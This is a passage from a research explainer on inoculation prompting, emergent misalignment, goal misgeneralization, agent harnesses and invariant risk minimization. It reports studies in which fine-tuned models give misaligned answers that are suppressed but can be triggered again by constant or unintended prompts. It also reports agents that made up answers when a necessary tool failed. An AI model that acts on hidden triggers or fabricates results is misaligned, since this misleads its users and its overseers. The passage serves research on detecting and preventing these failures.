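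Other controls checked whether suppression meant that the model had failed to learn the bad advice. The researcher scored how closely its answers to held-out medical questions matched the bad advice in the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model trained under neutral facts scored 0.473 without a prompt and 0.772 when a prompt was restored. A model trained with no added prompt scored 0.765. The first model had therefore learned the bad advice in full, but gave it less readily when the constant prompt was missing.

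The researcher also looked for a pattern associated with misalignment in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text. Subtracting the original model's average activations from those of the openly misaligned model gave a direction that distinguished the two. Removing this direction reduced the openly misaligned model's rate of bad answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random direction of the same size reduced it only to 21.1%. When the training prompts returned, whether neutral or malicious, the suppressed models moved along this direction to about halfway between a model trained on correct medical advice and the openly misaligned model. This suggests that much of the apparent removal of misalignment was temporary, although any model might shift in that direction under a malicious prompt.

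The suppression was also less complete than it appears from the 0.4% figure. On a broader set of 41 questions, the neutral-fact model gave 14.3% misaligned answers without its prompt. The model trained with the malicious prompt gave 3.6%, close to the original model's 3.7%, while the model with ordinary fine-tuning gave 37.4%. A model trained with 2,500 paraphrases of the malicious prompt gave 16.7%. This weaker protection is consistent with the calculation above, in which varying the wording causes more of the learned change to appear without a prompt.

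These results come from one base model, one dataset and one fine-tuning method. The researcher preregistered the comparison with the original model but added the tests on unseen sentences after looking at earlier results. When the system prompt was left out, the model still received one, because Qwen's software inserts a default. The experiment shows that a neutral constant prompt can come to switch learned behaviour on and off, but not how often this happens in larger models or with other data.

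### Triggers that nobody chose

Inoculated models can also give misaligned answers under prompts that developers would expect to be harmless. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the malicious prompt and found that it gave a substantial number of misaligned answers under prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so under the same prompts, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment.

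In another experiment, their training data included a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the trained models rarely or never identified as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. The inoculated models did so almost every time when given the training prompt, and at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behaviour, so the wide range here may not be typical.

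The Qwen model trained under the malicious prompt, however, gave no misaligned answers when the prompt's meaning was reversed. A developer therefore can't assume that a switch found in one model will exist in another.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model's activations predict the return of suppressed behaviour better than a prompt's wording does. They recorded the activations of inoculated Qwen2.5 models just before each answer and compared them with the average activations during training. The closer a test prompt brought the model to its training state, the more often the suppressed behaviour returned. For emergent misalignment, the rank correlations were 0.89 and 0.77 in models of two sizes, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. For capital letters,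 activation similarity reached about 0.9, while text similarity had a weak negative correlation. These are only correlations, but they suggest why a list of similarly worded prompts could miss important triggers.

Dubiński and colleagues also studied cues that varied across the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. Fish varied together with poison, as a proxy does with reward, whereas the neutral facts in the Qwen experiment were constant. Both became triggers, but only fish could have helped the model predict which answers would be harmful.

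### Making the constant vary

If the problem is that training never shows what should happen without the prompt, a natural remedy is to include examples that do. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) propose a version of this in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, called stratified inoculation prompting. It requires a small set of examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These examples receive varied ordinary prompts, unrelated statements and negations of the inoculation prompt, while the rest keep the inoculation prompt.

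The inoculation prompt then varies with the unwanted trait instead of staying constant. In the calculation above, clean examples with c = 0 would push u down, so v would produce the trait when the prompt is present. This is much like moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels.

In five setups, the researchers took clean examples equal to 5% of the data and repeated them until they filled 25% of the training positions. On average, the resulting models showed the unwanted trait no more often than models trained only on clean data when prompts did not request it. They also kept more of the wanted trait than models trained with ordinary inoculation. When the clean examples all had the same neutral prompt, unintended triggering of the unwanted trait declined only modestly. Varied prompts reduced it further, including for types of prompt held out of training.

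When examples were sorted incorrectly, most of the harm came from giving ordinary prompts to examples that contained the unwanted trait, which brought the trait back. Giving the inoculation prompt to clean examples did little damage. The original inoculation prompt still triggered the trait, because the method is designed to preserve the link between them.

Another remedy is to train without the sentence. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to produce the unwanted trait. They attach it to the model and keep it fixed while a second adapter learns from the mixed data, then discard the first. Like the sentence, the fixed adapter is constant during training, but it is part of the network rather than the input, so no prompt can put it back.

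This method produced fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. In three setups where inoculation prompting created them, the researchers found none with the basic version. Versions that learned when to apply the fixed adapter kept more of the wanted trait but also developed some triggers. Results varied widely across the nine setups, and the confidence intervals are too wide to show how much better the method is overall.

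Riché and colleagues also tested fixed adapters without the relevant trait. A random adapter of the same size gave results similar to ordinary fine-tuning. One trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted traits, which suggests that the model had tied some of what it learned to the adapter's presence. As with prompts, the unrelated adapter suppressed the unwanted trait, but less than a relevant one did.

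### From traits to goals

Most of these studies use supervised fine-tuning and measure traits of a model's text rather than goals, such as writing in Spanish or in capitals, or giving hostile answers to short questions. Pursuing a goal requires choosing actions over many steps and adapting them to what happens. A prompt that switches hostile answers on or off could also affect what an agent pursues, but these experiments don't test that.

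Reinforcement learning also differs because the model learns from its own answers, so a prompt changes which behaviours it tries as well as how it learns from them. Dubiński and colleagues approximated part of this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had written under the inoculation prompt. With that prompt present again, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts with similar or opposite meanings no longer triggered misalignment. Training on the model's own answers also helped a DeepSeek model but not a Qwen one.

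Training on written reasoning along with the answers also reduced misalignment. Under the original prompt, 3.1% of the DeepSeek model's answers were misaligned, compared with 6.3% when it was trained on the same answers without the reasoning. The reasoning often explained why a wrong answer was appropriate, so it may have worked as a longer and more varied inoculation prompt.

The same paper discusses experiments at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% during actual reinforcement learning. The tests left out the training prompt, so they do not show whether including it would bring the misalignment back. In related Anthropic experiments, safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained when the model worked as an agent. Chat and agent tasks differ in many ways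 besides format, so the comparison does not show which differences mattered.

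## Telling loss of skill from a change of goal

If the parcel robot fails to deliver on a green floor, it may have lost the ability to drive on that floor, or it may have driven skilfully to the wrong room. The same two explanations are possible when a language-model agent's score falls after developers move it to new tools. To tell which is right, researchers need a record of what the agent did instead of the task. They also need to separate the effect of changing a feature that was constant in training from the effect of a proxy that no longer matches the reward.

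### What each kind of change can do

Changing a constant can have three results. The agent may carry on as before, because the constant has little weight in its network. It may lose skill, as a language model did when researchers removed its start marker. Or it may stay skilful but pursue a different goal, as in the calculation where a new floor weakened the robot's response to the pigeonholes but not its response to the red door. We can't predict the result from the reward, because the constant never changed in training.

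The effect of separating a proxy from reward is easier to predict. If the surroundings are otherwise familiar, the agent's skills still work, and an agent that learned to follow the proxy typically keeps following it competently. The mouse that ran to the empty corner is the standard example. But an agent may have learned the intended cue well enough to follow it, or the conflict between the two cues may disrupt its behaviour. For example, the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines occasionally got stuck in a corner of the test maze.

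A real change of setting often makes both a loss of skill and a change of goal possible. A new office building has new floors and new doors, so a failed delivery there could have either cause.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization includes a test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It adapts a method that Laurent Orseau and colleagues published in 2018. The test takes a trajectory τ, which is the path an agent followed, and compares two explanations of it. In the first, an "agent" was trying to reach some goal R. In the second, a "device" was following a fixed rule d that nobody had optimized for any goal. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

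p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)·η(R), summed over goals

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d)·η(d), summed over devices.

The researchers tried this in a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where each possible goal was to reach a particular accessible square. A simulated agent takes the best move towards its goal with probability 1 − ε and a random move otherwise, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device detects only what is in the square ahead of it (nothing, a wall, the start or the goal) and has a fixed response to each, but it also makes some random moves.

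On a ten-step route toward a goal, suppose only one of the four moves brings the agent closer at each step. The agent makes that move with probability 1 − 3ε/4, and averaging the tenth power of this over ε gives about 0.12. If there are 400 equally plausible goals, this one contributes 0.12/400, or about 0.0003. Random moves would produce the same route about once in a million tries. The route is therefore about 300 times more probable under this goal than under random moves, even after dividing by 400.

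Langosco and colleagues built four kinds of trajectories to represent a policy that had learned to reach a fixed goal from a fixed start. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Trajectory | Agent | Device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
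| Start moved, mostly random steps | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If both explanations are equally plausible beforehand, the last column is p_agt/(p_agt + p_dev). In the second row, the logarithms differ by 15.9, so p_agt is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times p_dev. In the third row, the logarithms differ by about 3 in favor of the device explanation, which gives a probability of roughly 0.05. The published value is 0.0674 because the logarithms in the table are rounded.

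The second and fourth rows both count as goal-directed, but only the second counts as goal misgeneralization, because its reward is low. The same calculation can suggest which goal the agent was pursuing, since the probability of each goal given the path is proportional to p(τ | R)·η(R). A single path may be consistent with several goal squares, but if paths from different starting points all end at the old goal square, there is little doubt that the agent was pursuing that square.

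The trajectories in this check were made up, and the clear separation in the table partly reflects how the researchers built them. The result also depends on which devices the test allows. A quarter of the devices in this grid move right whenever the square ahead is empty, and they fit a long straight run to the right as well as any goal does. Only a few of the 400 goals fit it that well, so the test would probably attribute the run to a device. An agent that had learned "move right" as its goal could then fail the test in an empty room and pass it in a room with obstacles.

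Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun, they used a simpler measure: they counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that missed the coin and reached the end. Researchers studying language-model agents need a similar shortcut because nobody can list every goal such an agent might have.

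### Why a fixed tool name matters

A harness is the software through which a language model acts as an agent, including the prompts, tools, message formats and control code. When developers train a model with a single harness, all of these are constant features of its training.

Suppose the harness provides a tool named "execute_bash", which runs commands on a computer. The name is the same on every run, so it has no covariance with reward. But the model must write that name to use the tool. Let E be 1 if the model writes it correctly and 0 otherwise, and let Q be 1 if the command is the right one. The reward is then

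R = E·Q.

Early in training, E still varies. If the model gets the name right 80% of the time and, independently, the command right half the time, the average reward is 0.4 and

Cov(E, R) = 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.08.

Training therefore reinforces writing "execute_bash". It would equally reinforce copying whatever name appears in the list of tools, because both habits produce the same output as long as the name is fixed. As with the mouse, a constant in the environment turns a specific action into a proxy for a more general one.

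When a developer renames a tool, a model that has learned to write the tool's specific name will keep writing the old one, which no longer works. The model's goal may still be to do what the user asked, so this is most naturally described as a loss of skill.

### Training with 18 harnesses

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic evidence on changed harnesses in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They divided a harness into five components and made three versions of each.

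| Component | Base version | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | direct instructions | the same rules inside a product description or a story |
| Tool interface | names such as "execute_bash" | related names or meaningless identifiers, plus tools that do nothing |
| Observation | raw tool output | output surrounded by technical metadata |
| Context management | full history | summaries of older steps |
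| Workflow | no set procedure | a plan first, with or without a check every three steps |

This gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, of which they used 18 in training. They chose the 18 so that each version of a component appeared six times and each pair of versions from different components appeared exactly twice. A model trained on this set could not learn, for example, that meaningless tool names always come with a story prompt.

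They then tested the models on 18 other combinations and on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose harness was not one of the 243. The table gives pass rates for Qwen3-30B-A3B on ClawGym-Bench, a set of tasks that involve working with files.

| Harnesses used in training | Base harness | Unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base harness only | 59.8% | 48.1% | 46.0% |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6% | 58.6% | 49.6% |

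A model trained with one harness did 11.7 points worse on unseen combinations. With varied training, the gap was 1.0 point, and the model lost almost nothing on the base harness. The unseen combinations can't have been much harder, since the model with varied training scored nearly as well on them.

Training on the base harness alone still taught the model something general, since it improved the model's scores on both the unseen combinations and Claude Code. Before this training, those scores were 34.8% and 37.6%, respectively.

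"Unseen" here means only that the combinations were new, since every version of every component had appeared somewhere in the varied training. Claude Code is a harder test. Varied training gave an advantage of 3.6 points there, but the model still scored 10 points lower than on the base harness.

The constant's value also matters. Bai and colleagues trained a smaller model four times, each time with a different single harness, and averaged its scores over three benchmarks. On Claude Code, the averages ranged from 28.6% after training with the base harness to 36.1% after training with a more elaborate one, close to the 37.2% from training with varied harnesses.

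With the same training budget, using all 243 combinations worked less well than using the 18. Giving the smaller model each task in two similar harnesses instead of one raised its score on unseen combinations of ClawGym-Bench from 48.2% to 52.8%. Repeating each task in the same harness gave 49.8%, so extra practice explains only part of the gain. One possible reason for the rest is that seeing the same task in two harnesses shows the model more directly which details don't affect the solution.

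To find out what had improved, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rate 200 trajectories per harness on six behaviours, including tool use. Varied training helped most with tracking progress, following the required workflow and recovering from errors. This supports the view that single-harness training had left the model short of skill. But all six ratings measure how well the agent worked, not whether it was pursuing a different goal.

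### New environments and changed tools

Moving an agent to a completely different environment changes more than the harness. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, trained by reinforcement learning in one of five environments and tested in the other four. The environments included online shopping, web search, household tasks and a grid world called BabyAI. The larger model gained an average of 41 points in the environment it trained in, but only 3.4 points in the others.

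After training in BabyAI, the larger model's score on the shopping task fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI was the only environment that listed the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on this list. If they are right, the model lost skill because the list was always present in training.

The missing list may explain the failures that the researchers examined, but it does not reliably predict which transfers will fail. The smaller model, trained the same way, improved on the shopping task from 15.3 to 28.4, although that task also lacked the list. Its score on household tasks fell from 13.2 to 4.5, while the larger model's rose slightly.

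Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed tools in a more controlled way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about places and simple calculations, using supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They then renamed tools, replaced the names with random identifiers, or kept a familiar name but changed the description to forbid using the tool. In other tests, they altered a tool's calculation or reversed the order in which two tools had to run.

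Supervised models often chose tools by their familiar names instead of their new descriptions. After 800 training steps, accuracy was 50 points lower in the test with forbidden tools than with unchanged tools. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better when names changed, but both kinds did badly when the required order was reversed. They often used the old order even though the documentation gave the new one.

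In another test, a necessary tool returned a fatal error and no alternative existed. The supervised models typically gave an answer without mentioning the error. The reinforcement-learning models often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues say this is because every training task had a solution, so training never rewarded a refusal.

Because solvability was constant, "give an answer" became a proxy for "give an answer that the evidence supports". The reinforcement-learning models had recognized the problem, so their failure looks more like pursuit of the wrong goal than the renamed-tool failures do. However, the model refused in only 12.2% of these cases even before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not create all of the tendency to answer.

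Varying solvability in the training data helped the supervised models. When Lv and colleagues added examples with unrecoverable errors, along with other disturbances, the refusal rate after 800 steps rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. Using only the unrecoverable-error examples raised it to 99.2% but improved accuracy with changed tools much less.

### What a pass rate leaves out

A pass rate counts everything other than success as the same kind of failure. Suppose an agent pursues the intended goal with probability p and a proxy goal otherwise, and that it achieves whichever goal it pursues with probability s. On tasks where the two goals require different actions,

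share reaching the intended goal = s·p

share reaching the proxy goal = s·(1 − p)

share reaching neither = 1 − s.

A pass rate of 48% could mean that the agent always pursues the intended goal but reaches it only 48% of the time (s = 0.48, p = 1). It could also mean that the agent pursues the intended goal in half its runs and the proxy in the rest, and reaches whichever one it pursues 96% of the time (s = 0.96, p = 0.5). In the first case, 52% of runs reach neither goal. In the second, 48% reach the proxy and 4% reach neither.

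Researchers can therefore estimate s and p separately by recording all three outcomes, if the agent is about equally good at both goals and seldom reaches either by accident. Brown and Young did this in their mazes, where they also counted the episodes in which an agent reached neither object within 200 steps.

On tasks where the intended goal and the proxy coincide, even three outcomes cannot distinguish loss of skill from a change of goal, because an agent could switch completely from one goal to the other without any change in its pass rate. Bai and colleagues' benchmark was not designed to separate goals, so neither a high nor a low score in a new harness shows whether the agent's goal has changed.

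*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent in a grid world that always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but its presence still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. The agent's route can show this kind of influence when a record of success or failure might miss it.

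Some evidence suggests that a new harness can also change what a model tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, distinguish a model's capabilities (what it would succeed at if it tried) from its propensities (what it tends to do). They cite studies in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. A model that completes a harmful task has not lost skill in the ordinary sense. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary, and working as an agent changes the inputs, the available actions and the length of the interaction all at once.

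### Changing the constant, the proxy, or both

A factorial test varies two things separately and together. For the parcel robot, researchers would run deliveries with a grey or green floor, and with the red door on either the mailroom or the boiler room. When the boiler room has the red door, the mailroom should have a white one, since a blue one would introduce another unfamiliar feature. They would record whether the robot delivers to the mailroom, the boiler room or another room, or doesn't deliver at all.

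| Neither changed | Floor changed | Doors changed | Both changed | What the pattern would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mailroom | mailroom | mailroom | mailroom | The robot pursues the intended goal on both floors. |
| mailroom | mailroom | boiler room | boiler room | It follows the red door on both floors. |
| mailroom | nowhere | mailroom | nowhere | It pursues the intended goal on grey floors and loses skill on green ones. |
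| mailroom | nowhere | boiler room | nowhere | It follows the red door on grey floors and loses skill on green ones. |
| mailroom | mailroom | mailroom | boiler room | A green floor switches it from the pigeonholes to the red door. |
| mailroom | mailroom | boiler room | mailroom | A green floor switches it from the red door to the pigeonholes. |
| mailroom | another room | either | another room | A green floor brings out a third goal or a fixed habit. |

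The earlier gating calculation predicts the pattern in the fifth row. Changing only the floor would not reveal the switch, because the red door still leads to the mailroom, and neither would changing only the doors, because the pigeonholes still have the stronger pull on a grey floor. Researchers who ran only these two tests would wrongly conclude that the robot was safe in a building with both changes.

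One number summarizes whether the constant affects the choice between the two goals. If B is the share of completed deliveries that go to the boiler room, the interaction is

(B with both changed − B with floor changed) − (B with doors changed − B with neither changed).

The interaction is 0 if the robot follows the red door on both floors, 1 if it switches completely to the red door on green floors, and −1 if it makes the reverse switch. With 100 completed deliveries in each of the four conditions, the standard error is at most 0.1, so detecting a small interaction would require many more runs.

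The third and fourth rows leave the robot's goal on green floors unknown. Researchers could restore its driving skill by training it briefly on green floors, using corridors with a single unmarked door so that the training gives no information about whether to follow pigeonholes or red doors. They could then repeat the test. The extra training might itself change the robot's goal, so a control robot should receive the same training on grey floors.

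The factorial test works best on cases where pursuing the proxy always means missing the intended goal. A level that is distinguishing in the sense of Abdel Sadek and colleagues may not be enough, because some policies that are optimal for the proxy can still do well there. For example, if a mouse has two equally short routes to the corner and one passes the cheese, a corner-seeking mouse may collect the cheese anyway.

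For a language-model agent, the constant could be the tool names and the proxy could be a file's date. Suppose the agent is trained to edit the file a user requests, the tool names stay fixed, and the requested file is always the newest. Researchers could then test it with renamed tools, a request for an older file, or both. Editing the newest file instead of the requested one under the new names would indicate that the agent is pursuing the proxy, while repeated failed tool calls would indicate a loss of skill. Bai and colleagues varied only the harness, and their unseen combinations of components differed from the base harness in an average of 3.3 components, so their results cannot show which constant mattered or whether it affected the choice of goal.

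This test also needs the original model as a control, because a harness can change a score without any training. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction to encourage an agent to stop and report difficulties, after which a script told it to continue. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the agent has to discover, rose by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points across four model configurations. The agents also used more computation, which may account for some of the improvement. To isolate the effect of training, researchers can subtract the original model's change in score between two harnesses from the trained model's change.

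Researchers should also repeat the test on agents trained from several random seeds, because the preferences Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured varied with the seed.

### Small details that decide the goal

Researchers can use the factorial test only if they know which constant to change. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) studied a case where the relevant feature was not obvious. The environment was simple and had several possible goals, but an explicit input to the agent could specify only some of them. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and their choice of goal was often inexplicable.

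Dorn and colleagues propose that subtle features of the environment determined which goal an agent pursued, much as an explicit instruction would. They call this implicit goal conditioning. It resembles conditionalization in language models, where a fixed prompt can come to trigger a learned behaviour, but here the trigger may be a detail that nobody deliberately included. They offer this as an attempted explanation, not an established mechanism.

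A mixture of goals could also result from random choice. Researchers can check this by running the agent many times in each level. Suppose it reaches each of two goals in half of all runs. If it chooses at random, it should usually reach each goal three to seven times in ten runs of a single level. If the choice depends on details of the level, it should reach the same goal in nearly every run of a given level, with the goal varying between levels. Researchers could then change one detail at a time to find out which matter.

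A detail may reliably change where an agent goes without changing its goal. The agents that chose a yellow gem over a red line but went to a green line may have been following the image's green channel both times, although they seemed to switch from colour to shape.

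## What invariance-based learning theory says about each kind of feature

A factorial test helps only if researchers already suspect a particular constant feature or proxy. Invariance-based methods instead build the protection into training. They compare several training environments and keep the relations that are the same in all of them, on the theory that these relations will also hold in other environments.

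The parcel robot's two training buildings both have a grey floor, which is a constant, and a red door, which is a stable proxy because its link to reward is the same in both. Suppose a mail trolley also stands outside one door on each run. It is outside the mailroom on 90% of runs in the five-door building and 60% in the ten-door building. The trolley is then an unstable proxy, meaning its link to reward differs between training environments.

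### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of causes. The distribution of an outcome given its direct causes stays the same when other things change, provided nobody interferes with the outcome itself. Their method, invariant causal prediction, uses this property in reverse. It goes through every set S of features and accepts S if the outcome Y has the same distribution given those features in every environment. In the linear version, there must be one intercept μ and one list of weights γ, with zeros for features outside S, such that

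Y = μ + Xγ + ε

in every environment. The noise ε must be independent of the features in S and have the same distribution everywhere. The method's output is the intersection of the accepted sets, which is the list of features that belong to all of them.

The intersection is a cautious choice because the set of true causes should be among the accepted sets, so any feature in all of them must be a true cause. If the statistical test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability the intersection contains only true causes.

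Here is what the method does with the robot's early runs, when the robot picks doors at random. Each number is the average reward when the listed features are present.

| Features in the set | Five-door building | Ten-door building | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.1 | rejected |
| Grey floor | 0.2 | 0.1 | rejected |
| Trolley outside the door | 0.9 | 0.6 | rejected |
| Red door | 1 | 1 | accepted |
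| Pigeonholes | 1 | 1 | accepted |
| Pigeonholes and grey floor | 1 | 1 | accepted |

The method rejects the trolley. It accepts both the red door (the stable proxy) and the pigeonholes (the intended cue), but those two sets have no feature in common, so the output is empty. If the company added a third building where the red door sometimes led elsewhere, the method would reject the red door. It would then output the pigeonholes, as long as no combination of the other features predicted reward equally well in all three buildings.

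Now consider the constant. Suppose the method accepts S with intercept μ, and we add a feature C that always equals c. For any weight v on C, we can lower the intercept by vc and get the same predictions:

(μ − vc) + v·c + Xγ = μ + Xγ.

The noise is unchanged too, so the method also accepts S with C added. Removing C from any accepted set leaves another accepted set, because the intercept can absorb whatever C contributed. C can therefore never be in the intersection of the accepted sets.

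This is true even if C is a real cause. For example, suppose every door in both buildings was unlocked. The robot can't deliver through a locked door, so unlocked doors are a cause of reward, but the method would leave them out. So a feature's absence from the output is not evidence that the feature is harmless.

Peters and colleagues also give conditions under which the method finds all the causes. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, it is enough for each feature to have an environment where something shifts that feature alone, such as an experiment that fixes it at a value other than its usual average. The training data contain no such experiment for a feature that kept the same value throughout training.

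### Colored MNIST and matching distributions

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of measured features, and in the worst case it tests every subset, or about a million for 20 features. It is hard to apply to images because pixels are not causes. Later methods instead learn a representation Φ(X), a set of numbers that a network computes from the input, and impose invariance on that representation.

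Arjovsky and colleagues built a test task for such methods, called Colored MNIST, from images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or green. Its colour agrees with the label on 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Colour is thus an unstable proxy, but it predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments.

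Every image has a black background, which is a constant. Suppose each image also has a dot in one of two corners, and the dot's position agrees with the label on 85% of images in both training environments and on 10% at test. The dot's position is then a stable proxy and, averaged over the training data, exactly as reliable as colour.

One family of methods learns a representation whose distribution is the same in every environment. The black background meets this condition because it never changes. Colour alone also meets it, because the labels are balanced and half the images in each environment are red. Shape alone and the dot alone meet it for the same reason. Shape and colour together do not, because they agree on 65% of images in one environment and 70% in the other. A method that enforced exact matching could therefore keep only one of the two, and colour gives the lower training error.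 In the robot's buildings described earlier, the same matching would discard the pigeonholes and keep the floor.

A stricter version matches the distribution of the representation across environments separately for each label. The background and the dot still pass, but colour fails because 80% of the images labelled 1 are red in one environment and 90% in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this version could in principle solve Colored MNIST but would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments.

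### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization looks for a representation on which a single classifier w is the best possible one in every environment at once. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

minimize Σ R_e(w∘Φ), summed over training environments,

subject to w being the classifier with the lowest R_e(w∘Φ) in each environment e.

This is difficult to compute, because checking the constraint means solving another optimization problem for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty:

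minimize Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ·(slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ is the whole predictor, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The slope measures whether the loss in environment e would fall if all the predictions were scaled slightly up or down. If a predictor is too confident in one environment and too cautious in another, at least one slope is nonzero. λ sets how heavily nonzero slopes count.

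A small calculation shows how the penalty treats each feature. Code the label y and each varying feature x as +1 or −1, predict a·x, and let the loss be half the squared error. The slope at w = 1 is then

a(a − ρ_e), where ρ_e = E[xy] = 2 × (share of images where x agrees with y) − 1.

| Feature | ρ in the two environments | Nonzero weight with no penalty | Loss at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
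| Shape (intended cue) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Colour (unstable proxy) | 0.6 and 0.8 | none | – |
| Dot (stable proxy) | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.255 |

Ordinary training on colour alone would give a weight of 0.7, which is too high for one environment and too low for the other. The slopes are 0.07 and −0.07, so their squares add up to 0.0098. The losses in the two environments add up to 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the shape rule. The shape rule therefore scores better than this colour rule only if λ is above about 24, and a weaker penalty would leave the proxy in place.

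The penalty does not discourage use of the dot, because the dot has the same relation to the label in both environments. The dot also predicts the label with lower loss than the shape does. The best invariant predictor therefore uses both features and follows the dot whenever they disagree. Ordinary training on shape and colour learns the same rule, with colour in place of the dot. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, calculated that this rule is wrong on 90% of images once the colour is reversed. Invariant risk minimization would fail in the same way when the dot is reversed.

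In the actual task, which has no dot, the method worked well.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The 66.9% somewhat overstates the penalty method's performance because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, Arjovsky and colleagues selected its settings partly by how well it did in the test environment. With randomly drawn settings, the method still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. But the network with the best score on the training objective did notably worse at test than a predictor that always outputs zero.

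### Why the penalty cannot see a constant

Suppose the predictor also has an intercept b and a weight v on the background, coded as c. Together they add b + vc to every training prediction. The losses and slopes depend only on the predictions, so b and v affect them only through this total. Since the labels in Colored MNIST are balanced, the best total is zero. If c = 1, the total is zero when b and v are both 0, but also when b = 5 and v = −5. In the second case, the predictor would add 5 to its prediction for any image whose background is coded 0.

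Gradient descent from zero would not produce that pair, with or without the penalty. The gradient with respect to v is always c times the gradient with respect to b, and this holds for the penalty's gradient too, so the constant gets the same c²/(1 + c²) share of the offset in both cases.

The same argument applies to a constant that multiplies a goal feature. Two networks that give identical outputs on every training input have identical losses and invariance penalties, even if one would avoid the pigeonholes on a green floor. No objective calculated only from outputs on training inputs can distinguish them, however many grey-floored environments there are. Weight decay can distinguish them because it depends on the weights.

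### Unstable proxies that combine into a stable one

The penalty can also fail to exclude unstable proxies when there are several of them. Suppose two proxies, A and B, each equal the label times some strength, plus noise of the same size. In one training environment A has strength 1 and B has strength 2, and in the other the strengths are swapped. Neither proxy is stable, but their sum has strength 3 in both environments, so it is stable and invariant risk minimization does not exclude it. A third environment where both have strength 1 would rule out the sum, and no other combination of A and B has the same nonzero strength in all three.

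Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved a general version of this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, another d_e features have a relation that varies with the environment, and the observed input is a linear mixture of them all. With more than d_e training environments, any solution that satisfies the constraint uses only the fixed features, apart from degenerate cases. With d_e or fewer environments whose average feature values are linearly independent, there is a solution that satisfies the constraint, uses the varying features, and has lower training loss than the intended one, so optimizing the objective perfectly gives the wrong predictor.

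This requirement is hard to meet because a photograph or document probably has far more varying features than there are separate data sources. Under an earlier sufficient condition from Arjovsky and colleagues, the number of environments required also grows with the number of input dimensions. They called this condition pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Colored MNIST has only one varying proxy, so two environments are enough by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, although the images are not a linear mixture of features.

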